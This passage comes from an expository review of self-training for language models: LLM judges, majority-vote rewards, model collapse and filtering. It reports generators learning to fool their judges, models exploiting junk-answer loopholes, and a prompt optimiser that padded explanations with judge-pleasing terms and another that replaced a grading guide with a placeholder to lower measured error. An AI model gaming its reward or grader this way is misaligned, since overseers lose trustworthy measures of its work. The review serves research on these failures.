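Zhou also tried telling the judge to solve each problem itself before grading, and to reject the answer when unsure. After training, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Under a stricter procedure, the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the generator's, and could accept only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, although the judge was the same model and could still see the generator's answer.

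A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. If its mistakes are independent of the generator's answer, its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems without seeing the generator's answer, so its limit was 7%. Its actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, which implies that it was taking its "own" answer from the generator's.

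The fix also worked during training. Zhou had the judge produce its own answer without seeing the generator's, and gave the reward when the two matched. Across three runs, this method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, and it was also nearly flat when the answer key was used instead.

These effects are large, but the setup favours the repair in several ways. Zhou switched off reasoning only for the generator, so the same model got 21% of the problems right as a generator and 93% as a judge. A real self-improving system would normally let the generator reason too, which would remove most of the judge's advantage.

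The judge also has to be able to solve the task. On programming problems, having the judge answer first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, but narrowed it from 38 to 23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The 7% limit no longer holds if the generator and judge make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model may. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which an essay or a medical opinion doesn't have.

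Some of the benefit may come from more thinking before the verdict. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma generator, the judge that solved problems first could write 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge had 256. The ordinary judge's reply format also put the score before the explanation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) found that putting the explanation first raised a code-quality judge's exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, with the grading rules unchanged. Four rounds of rewriting those rules had not improved agreement. A model calibrated to human reviewers supplied most of the reference scores, so the result only partly measures agreement with people.

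### How far the finding extends

Zhou's paper is a preprint by a single author, and its largest judge has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models are likely to have. The repeat runs with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, which differed only in their random seeds, best indicate how consistent the effect is. In three of the five runs, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points and the gap widened from 41 points to between 56 and 63. In the other two, the acceptance rate fell slightly. Accuracy hardly changed in any of them. Drift was therefore likely but not certain, even with the same model, task and judge.

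Earlier results are also mixed. Simonds and colleagues' model learned to fool its judge under most prompts, but on Qi and colleagues' logic puzzles, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions after training.

The clearest counter-example is *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition maths, using a judge about 15 times larger that gives the probability that an answer is correct instead of a verdict. The judge was calibrated, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. To calibrate it, the researchers fitted two settings on 1,024 answers with known labels, then froze the judge. Those labels gave it some outside information at the start, but it had no access to reference answers during training.

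Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the generator's true accuracy, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on random rewards reached only 72.8%, so most of the gain came from the judge's scores.

The comparison run does not support crediting calibration for these results. A second judge, built on the same underlying model with its probabilities read out in the ordinary way, had twice the calibration error. Its scores did not inflate either, and on average they stayed 9 to 13 points below the truth. Training against it also raised accuracy to 75.5%, and Agnihotri and Kapoor could not statistically distinguish this result from the calibrated judge's. Each condition had only one run, and the researchers' own company built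 the calibrated judge.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to Zhou's conditions, because it used only problems the generator mostly failed. True accuracy was 17%, so the judge's average score could have exceeded it by up to 83 points. The judge did become overconfident, with an average score of 28%, but the share of wrong answers it marked correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the 50 steps.

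This suggests that low accuracy alone does not produce drift. Before training in Zhou's main experiment, 51% of the generator's answers were wrong but accepted by the judge. On the hard maths problems in the calibrated-judge experiment, the figure was about 8%. When Zhou used Llama as both generator and judge, the judge initially accepted only 13% of wrong answers, and the inflation was weaker. Training has fewer errors to reinforce when the judge rejects most wrong answers, although 100 steps may be too few for rare errors to spread.

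### Predicting which errors spread

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea on 14 known patterns of junk answer that can fool a judge, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. They define a pattern's exposure as how often the generator writes it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step, while one that appears in only 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about once.

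A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained against seven judges in 36 runs. In 12 of these runs, the model began to exploit at least one pattern, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of the 12 was this also the pattern the judge accepted most often, so an audit of the judge alone would have picked the wrong pattern half the time. The judges accepted junk answers even though they could see the reference answer.

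Blocking one loophole did not always stop the model from exploiting others. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one pattern, and each time the model learned to exploit another. In two of these runs, the rule rejected the pattern that the model had previously exploited first, but this delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so each reward has a larger effect when few answers earn one. An accepted junk answer counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

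The untrained model wrote these patterns only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples containing them before testing the prediction. Control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The result therefore shows which of several available loopholes a model will exploit first, but little about how often a model discovers a new one. Any model that makes mistakes already writes plausible wrong answers like those in Zhou's experiment, even without such fine-tuning.

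### Selection and prompts

The effect also appears when a model's weights stay fixed. Gao and colleagues had already shown this for reward models with their best-of-n curve, and Zhou found the same with a judge model on 120 recent programming problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its reasoning switched on, wrote 16 programs for each problem and then judged them by reading the code without running it. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points above the share that passed the unit tests. When the judge picked one program from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Accuracy was low here even though reasoning was unrestricted, which answers part of the objection to the maths experiment.

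Zhou also cites Pan and colleagues (2024), who observed judge scores inflate when one model repeatedly revised and graded its own output.

Prompts can drift in a similar way. Wahi describes contract-review systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to earn better scores from a judge. One rewrite told the reviewing model to begin every explanation with a set preamble full of terms that scored well with the judge. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at finding faults in contracts. This field report has one author, uses private data and gives no figures for the unchanged precision, so it is best read as an example of what can happen.

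In another case from the same report, the optimiser was supposed to improve a judge of code quality but replaced the judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered ratings, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best version.

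Prompts are easier to inspect and reverse than weights, but Wahi cautions in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that a short, readable change to a prompt can still have effects that are hard to foresee. The paper compares optimisation of weights, selection and prompts, and its small calculation with five possible outputs helps explain why overoptimisation does not always follow the same curve.

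When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, picking the highest-scoring output from larger and larger samples first raises the true score from 0.31 to 0.68, because good outputs also score well. The true score then falls towards 0.10 as the samples include the overrated outputs more often and these get picked. When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, which is also the worst, the true score falls from the start. The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments resembles the first case. Zhou's experiment is closer to the second, since the judge accepted most wrong answers before training started and the generator's accuracy did not rise early in training.

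## Learning from agreement among the model's own answers

The model attempts each question many times, a program treats the most common final answer as correct, and training rewards the attempts that reached it. Good presentation can mislead a judge that reads solutions, but it doesn't affect this vote, which counts only final answers. The vote is still an internal judge, though nobody has to write a judging prompt or train a reward model.

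Two groups developed reinforcement learning methods based on this idea in 2025. Zuo and colleagues called theirs test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, because it trains on the test questions, without the correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues presented a very similar method and used it mainly on separate training questions.

### How a vote becomes a reward

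Suppose the model attempts a maths question eight times, and the right answer is 15. Four attempts give 12, three give 15 and one gives 20.

1. A program extracts the final answers and picks the most common one, 12.
2. The four attempts that gave 12 receive a reward of 1, and the other four receive 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.5, from each. The attempts that gave 12 now have a score of +0.5 and the others −0.5.
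4. The update makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

With an answer key, the three attempts that gave 15 would have scored +0.625 and the other five −0.375. The vote therefore gave seven of the eight attempts a reward with the wrong sign. If 15 had won the vote, both methods would have given the same rewards.

A real training step does this for many questions at once and combines the results into a single update. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, with 32 attempts at each. The updated model then generates the answers for the next batch's vote.

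### What happens to a single question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads if training considers one question in isolation. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. An update that fully optimised the reward would change p to

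p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over three updates. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so the model in the example would become almost certain of 12.

Their theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update raises that answer's probability. It concludes that this probability converges to 1, while the combined probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. That rate is a best case, because each step of real training moves only part of the way to the optimum. The second assumption is also slightly too weak for the conclusion, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, likewise describe voting as an extreme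 form of sharpening that drives the model to its dominant answer.

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. They rewarded confidence instead of agreement, but their theory treats both as forms of the same process. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. It switched from a wrong answer to the right one on two problems, and from the right answer to a wrong one on the remaining problem.

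### Early gains and later collapse

Training on thousands of questions works better than this suggests, at least for a while. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of competition problems and tested it on other contest problems. With two of the collections, MATH and past AIME contest papers, the model trained on its own majority answers was, at its best, as accurate as one trained on the correct answers.

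The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Training on votes at first raised test accuracy about as much as training on true answers, but accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The vote-trained model's peak was about 75% of the accuracy that the other model eventually reached. On all three collections, vote training's peak accuracy was still roughly double the starting accuracy.

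After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every question with 1, accompanied by incoherent text. When every attempt gives the same answer, the vote is unanimous and every attempt earns the full reward. The average reward jumped just as test accuracy collapsed.

The single-question theorem does not predict this collapse. If the model had settled on its initial majority answer to each question, it would have ended up about as accurate as those majority votes, which are usually more accurate than a single attempt. Instead, it gave the same answer to every question, so its majority answer must have changed on most of them, contrary to the theorem's first assumption. The theorem explains how an error becomes fixed on one question, but the collapse comes from something that spreads across questions.

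He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They tried five kinds of reward based on agreement or confidence and varied four training settings, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Their most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Voting was among the slowest of the five rewards to fail. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself.

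### Knowing when to stop

A small number of true answers is enough to detect when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the answers only to track accuracy during training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at almost the same step as on the other test sets, so stopping there kept nearly all the gains. The reward could not have been used to find the peak, because it was still rising at that point. But early stopping does not let the model improve further, and on DAPO it leaves the model well short of what training on true answers achieves.

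Two other changes prevented the collapse for as long as they ran the training. The first was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, which kept accuracy from falling over three full passes and brought it close to the level reached by training on the whole collection with true answers. They could select this third without an answer key by choosing the questions on which the model's attempts agreed most. The second was to take all the votes from the original model before training and never update them. Fixed votes can be wrong, but because they don't change during training, they cannot shift towards a single answer for every question as the model's own answers can.

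Test-time training also stayed stable on a set of 30 AIME problems. With so few questions, the model's attempts at each one soon agreed. Once they all agree, each reward equals the average, so the question no longer contributes to the update. If the agreed answer is wrong, it stays wrong but stops influencing the model. The gains over voting without training were modest.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

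Some results cannot be explained by looking at each question separately. Zuo et al. found that test-time training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only reinforced each question's initial majority answer, majority voting could not be more accurate after training than before. He et al. also found that training on any one of six problems, with a reward that mostly favoured wrong answers, led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The model's confidence tended to favour correct solutions on those two problems, but the improvement still had to come from training on a different one.

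Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the batch is the right unit of analysis. Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's weights. The training program adds these gradients and updates the shared weights once. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.83% of the change in the model's output on that question. In batches of 8, it accounted for 3% to 30%, depending on the model.

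These percentages make the effect look somewhat smaller than it is. In Wilson and colleagues' measurements, a step ten times as large produces a change about a hundred times as large, so the percentages behave like squared distances. A share of 0.83% corresponds to about 9% of the distance moved, which is still small enough that the other questions determine most of what happens.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions with usable true-answer signals. The vote-based update from the whole batch was still expected to improve the model on 82% of those 76. In the earlier example, the question's own contribution to the update pushes the model towards 12, but the rest of the batch may teach it a better method that leads to 15.

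### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G_true be the batch update that an answer key would give and G_vote the update from votes. Wilson and colleagues split the vote-based update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s)·G_true + E

Here s is the shrinkage, the part of the true-answer update that is missing from the vote-based update. E is the misdirection, the part of the vote-based update at right angles to the true-answer update. Shrinkage mostly slows training, as a smaller learning rate would, while misdirection moves the model in a different direction. R is the size of E relative to G_true, so R = 0 means no misdirection.

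Whether R is large depends on how the errors from different questions add up. If they point in unrelated directions, they behave like a random walk, and four times as many errors produce a total only twice as long. The useful signal has a direction in common across questions, so in a large batch it grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions. The formula for this is

R² = ε · (a²/b²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_E] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_G]

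B is the number of questions, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The typical size of one question's error is a, and the typical size of its true-answer gradient is b. Coherence is the average alignment between questions, written ρ_E for the errors and ρ_G for the true-answer gradients.

Suppose half the majorities are wrong, a equals b, and ρ_G is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_E = 0), R is 0.29 in a batch of 256 and 0.10 in a batch of 2,560. If the error rate is the same but the errors are as coherent as the signal (ρ_E = 0.02), R is 0.54 in the smaller batch and 0.50 in the larger one, and it cannot fall below 0.5 at any batch size.

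For Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients based on the true answers had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 on questions where it was wrong. The errors from voting had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002 on the same two groups, about as low as for a completely random reward. These errors were largely specific to individual questions, so they mostly cancelled out.

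### The match on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of two updates using their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Two updates based on true answers had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different questions, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Vote-based updates agreed with true-answer updates about as well. After correcting for this sampling noise, the researchers estimated the cosine between vote-based and true-answer updates at between 0.997 and 1.013 on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Values above 1 are due to estimation error, since a cosine cannot exceed 1.

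The main comparison left out questions that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. An answer key gives no training signal on these questions, but a vote often does. When the researchers included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75. An actual step of vote training therefore contains considerably more misdirection than the main comparison shows, even if most of it averages out over many questions.

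The clearest test kept the error rate the same and changed only the pattern of errors. The researchers took the true rewards on 636 questions and reversed some of them, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct attempts wrong and the shortest incorrect attempts right. The table gives the corrected cosine between each resulting update and the update from true answers.

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
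| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The 30% random figure is the least precise. With 30% of rewards reversed at random, a correct attempt receives 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The difference falls from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update points in the right direction but has only 40% of its original size. Under the length rule, training on every question pushes the model toward short attempts, and at 30% this push is stronger than the push toward correct ones.

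Rewards that favour one kind of response on every question also gave cosines below 1, at 0.982 for a learned reward model and 0.969 for a reward based on the model's confidence, after adjustment for length. These deviations are small, but larger batches do not remove them. They may help explain why training against a judge that reads solutions can go wrong so quickly. Zhou's judge accepted short, tidy but wrong solutions to many kinds of problems, and an error of that kind pushes training in the same direction on every question.

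### Why the match does not last

Wilson and colleagues compared updates at fixed points in training. Their full runs used only Qwen3-4B-Base, with 256 questions per step and at most 26 steps. By step 20, training with voting had raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training with true answers. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. Voting therefore produced 90% of the single-attempt gain from true answers, but only about a quarter of the majority-vote gain.

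Training on majority votes corrected some wrong majorities, which the single-question theorem rules out. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a correct majority answer by step 20. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. The training did not include these problems, so the corrections came from learning on other problems.

The errors also did not cancel perfectly over time. The error at one step, measured as the difference between the vote-based and true-answer updates, had an average cosine of 0.03 with the error at another step. The corresponding average was 0.40 for the true-answer updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The small component the errors shared made them accumulate slightly faster than a random walk. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap with true answers, and Wilson and colleagues have no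 full explanation for it.

These findings are compatible with the later collapse. Even if a model's early mistakes were unrelated, its errors become coherent once it begins to favour one answer for every question, and a batch cannot cancel coherent errors. Batch size may also have mattered. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, whereas Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common signal outweighs the question-specific part only above roughly 40 to 65 questions. However, errors can also cancel over several small steps, so the small batches may not explain the collapse. Nobody has yet shown whether large batches prevent the collapse or only delay it, and a run of 26 steps is too short to tell.

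Wilson and colleagues expect votes to mislead when many questions involve the same misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors add up, but they did not test either case. A model that habitually counts fence posts as if they were gaps would be off by one on many problems, and the votes on all of them would reward that habit.

They also found that at step 20, fixed votes from the original model produced only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for fresh votes, even though they were almost as accurate (33% of majorities were correct, against 35%). Shafayat and colleagues, however, found that fixed votes made long runs more stable. The results need not conflict, since taking smaller steps towards a fixed target can be slower but safer.

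### Checking votes by running code

A program can sometimes reveal that the most common answer is wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to write, for each attempt, a short Python program that recomputes the answer from the problem. If the program's output matched the attempt's answer, that attempt's vote counted several times, typically five.

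In the earlier example, suppose the code confirms two of the three attempts that gave 15 and none of those that gave 12. The answer 15 now has 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 votes and beats 12, which has 4. But if the code also wrongly confirms two of the attempts that gave 12, that answer has 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 votes and wins again.

The method did better than plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of maths problems, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest relative gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or one and a half more problems out of 30. Accuracy reached 18.3% when the verifier gave a verdict without running any code, so running the code accounted for about half of the gain. When the model wrote the checking code for its own attempts, accuracy reached only 16.7%, although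 two other models kept most of their gains this way.

The code probably failed to correct most of the wrong majority answers on the hardest problems. It changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems but only 5.4% of AIME problems, even though the majority was wrong much more often on AIME. Without any training, a vote over 16 attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on only 19% of the AIME problems.

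A more reliable tool made a much larger difference. On knights-and-knaves puzzles with two people, plain voting lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When Liao and colleagues had the verifier translate the puzzles into logical constraints and check them with Z3, a constraint solver, accuracy rose to 78.5%. Z3 can solve a correctly translated puzzle by itself, so using this check is close to having the correct answers.

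The quality of the check depends on the model that writes it. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier was right about 73% of the time. Counting only confirmed attempts worked worse than giving them extra weight. A 0.5-billion-parameter verifier often copied the answer from the attempt and wrote a program that only printed it. With this verifier, a generator of the same size scored 32.0% on MATH-500, below the 34.6% it reached with plain voting.

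## What repeated rounds of self-training converge to

Training on majority votes can end with a model that gives the same answer to every question. Other loops have different outcomes, depending on what enters them in each round. The simplest loop has no judge, and each model trains on whatever the previous one wrote.

With unlimited data and perfect training, nothing would change in such a loop. A model that learns to predict its predecessor's outputs minimises

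H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

Q is the predecessor's distribution over outputs and R is the successor's. Training cannot change H(Q), the entropy of Q, and D is the KL divergence between Q and R. The training loss is lowest when R = Q, meaning the successor copies its predecessor exactly. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim conclude in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) that imitation alone gives a model no direction in which to improve. Real loops have limited data and imperfect training, so the copies usually get worse.

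### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline in performance as successive models train on more and more output from earlier ones. It often begins with the loss of rare cases. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use an unusual but valid method, and the next model trains on 100 of its answers. The chance that none of the 100 uses the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a successor that exactly copies the frequencies in its training data will never use the method, and neither will any later model trained the same way.

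Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as V, the chance that two random answers differ. If each model copies the frequencies in N samples from the last one, then on average

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/N) · Vₜ

Half the diversity is gone after 69 rounds with 100 samples per round, and after about 6,900 rounds with 10,000 samples. The formula covers only the loss due to sampling, because language models don't copy frequencies exactly and can sometimes produce a method missing from their training data.

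Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*, and other early papers confirmed that training only on the previous model's output degrades quality. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. After five rounds of training on its own unfiltered programs, the model solved 22.7% of the training problems per attempt, the same as at the start. But the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 69.8% to 39.6%. On school maths, where the model was also tested on new problems, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.3%.

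The loss can also be uneven across skills. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, estimated which maths skills Llama-3-8B had mastered before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. Some already strong skills, such as solving problems about money, improved, while weak ones such as algebra and scheduling got worse. This resembles a failure of Schaul's coverage condition, because a model that writes its own practice questions tends to write the kind it already handles well.

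Luo and colleagues then focused question generation on weak skills and selected questions on which the model's plausible answers disagreed. Qwen3-4B's average on four benchmarks rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% using a standard way of generating questions. A stronger outside model checked the answers under every method, so these gains don't come from a closed loop.

### Keeping real data, or filtering

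Collapse is most severe when synthetic data replaces all earlier data. In the sampling example, a fixed set of human-written answers would restore the unusual method whenever it disappeared by chance. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists theoretical results showing that adding clean data in every round mitigates collapse for many kinds of model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that test error can stay bounded if developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it, though a model with bounded error need not improve. Stability also depends on the first model's quality and how the amount of training data changes over time, according to the summary in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026).

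*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) claims that recovery is "nearly impossible" once a model has collapsed. In the sampling example, this holds only while no new real data enters the loop, because such data can restore the lost method.

Filtering offers another way out. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a single round in which a model learns yes-or-no labels from filtered synthetic data. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

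p* = 1 / (1 + false-positive rate / true-positive rate)

and perfectly wrong if it is above. The threshold is the point at which the filter accepts as many wrong labels as correct ones. A filter that accepts 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones can cope with up to 80% wrong labels, while a filter that accepts both equally often can cope with only 50%. The abrupt switch depends on the simplified setting, but the formula explains why a filter doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

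Choosing a good filter is harder. Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was within 1% of the truth on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate on only 19.2%. The model's confidence therefore didn't help in this task, although it did in Huang and colleagues' sharpening experiments. A stronger model is not always a better filter either. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama 2, training on the ones Llama 3 selected worked less well than training on the ones Llama 2 selected itself.

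### Convergence to the verifier's beliefs

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed an imperfect filter over many rounds. They call it a verifier, and it may be a person or another model. Their mathematical setting is linear regression, where the model has to learn a list of p numbers, θ*, that links inputs x to an outcome:

y = xᵀθ* + noise

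The model makes its first estimate from real data and then trains only on its own filtered outputs. The verifier has its own belief about the right numbers, θ_c, and accepts an example when

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The model receives only the verifier's decision to accept or reject each example.

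The theorem states that there is a retraining procedure, and a constant ρ between 0 and 1, for which the model's estimate θ̂ₖ after k rounds satisfies

E‖θ̂ₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ̂₀ − θ_c‖² + pσ² · Σⱼ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ

The sum runs over rounds j = 0 to k − 1, σ² is the variance of the noise, and nⱼ is the number of accepted examples for each of the p numbers. If nⱼ grows without limit, both terms shrink to zero and the model converges to θ_c, the verifier's belief, which matches the truth only if the verifier has no bias.

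For example, suppose a model is learning a single number whose true value is 10. The model starts at 8, and the verifier gives higher scores to outputs closer to 11. The model's outputs scatter around 8, the verifier keeps mostly the higher ones, and training on those moves the model up. If each round removes 20% of the remaining distance to 11, the model reaches about 9.5 after three rounds, almost exactly 10 after five, and 10.7 after ten. Its error falls from 2 to nearly zero, then rises towards 1. A model that started at 9.5 would also pass 10, but it would end with twice its initial error.

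A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but doesn't change what it converges to. The model improves early on because its first estimate, based on limited real data, contains random error that filtering reduces, though filtering also adds the verifier's systematic error. Even with a perfect verifier, convergence takes several rounds, because each round removes only part of the initial error.

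The theorem proves only that such a procedure exists, not that every filtered loop behaves this way, and its conditions are narrow. It assumes a fixed verifier and inputs from fixed, perpendicular directions, which split the problem into p separate problems with one number each. It also assumes that the verifier accepts only examples close to its own estimate, which is near the truth. A language-model judge may also accept plausible nonsense that it would never write, so a generator that exploits the judge can end up much further from the truth.

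Yi and colleagues' experiments go beyond linear regression. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. In each round, a verifier network kept the 10% of images of each digit that looked most real. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality fell sharply. The best verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, so its filtering passed on information that the generator lacked. With verifiers trained on less data, quality plateaued early or declined, as the theory predicts.

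They also trained a small language model to summarise news. It improved over the early part of 15 filtered rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered training brought no clear gain. The filter was an external check because it scored summaries by their word overlap with human-written references. The experiment therefore supports the claim that filtering helps, but it doesn't test the effect of a biased judge.

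### Conditions for good filtering to work

An accurate filter does not guarantee convergence. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) treated the filter's reward as the true measure of quality and asked how many accepted examples each round needs. If every round uses the same number, n₀, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the model's final reward is at least c/√n₀ below the best possible, for some constant c, no matter how many rounds it runs. The latest round always adds random error, so later rounds need more examples than earlier ones. In the simplest case, the best plan increases the number exponentially.

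Stricter filtering is not always better either. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied linear regression with a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts answers with errors below a threshold. A stricter threshold leaves fewer examples. If the answers vary too little, it also favours examples the old model already got right, which leaves less to learn. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, tightening the threshold can first reduce the model's error and then increase it.

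If each round updates all the parameters and the threshold is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers, the initial error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Some randomness is useful because the verifier can only choose among answers that differ.

### Weak external data

Amin and colleagues asked how good outside answers need to be if developers can recognise when the model's answer is correct. Their procedure repeats four steps.

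1. The model answers each prompt k times, and a perfect quality check keeps a correct answer if there is one.
2. The prompts that received no correct answer go to an outside source, such as a person.
3. At least a share β of the source's answers are correct, but nobody knows which ones. All of them enter the training data with a small total weight α.
4. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

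They prove that the model answers at least a share 1 − ε of the prompts correctly, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/T, after

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, provided that k is at least (2 log T + log |P|)/β, where |P| is the number of prompts. Suppose that only 10% of the outside answers are correct, the target is 95% accuracy, and α is set equal to ε. The bound is then 58 rounds, and with 7,000 prompts the model needs about 170 attempts at each one per round.

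It works because a single correct outside answer gives the model a chance of producing that answer itself. The correct answer then passes the quality check, and copies of it accumulate in the training data. Prompts that remain unsolved go back to the outside source, so the share the model cannot solve shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β per round. If the outside answers are never correct, a model that starts out wrong on every prompt cannot learn the correct answers.

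The result is less general than the phrase "weak data" suggests, because only the outside answers are weak. The theorem requires a check on the model's own answers that never makes a mistake, an outside source that keeps getting a share β right even when only the hardest prompts are left, and a model that fits its training data perfectly. Amin and colleagues leave imperfect checks for future work. The theorem therefore applies to loops with something like an answer key, and we can conclude little from it about loops that rely on an internal judge.

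The experiments are consistent with the theory, though the supposedly outside source was the original Gemma 2 2B model. It was allowed 56,000 attempts per round at the problems sent to it, and its correct attempts were selected using the answer key. After five rounds on school maths, test accuracy was 37.1% with filtering alone and 44.6% with the extra answers. Sending the source random problems instead of unsolved ones gave 42.0%, so most of the gain came from having extra answers and the rest from concentrating on unsolved problems. On programming problems, the extra answers made no clear difference to test results.

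### How much external data is enough?

Zenil and colleagues analyse this question without any filter. Let P be the distribution the model should learn and Qₜ the model's distribution in round t. Each new model is a mixture of the two, with a share aₜ from the external data:

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ

Subtracting P from both sides gives

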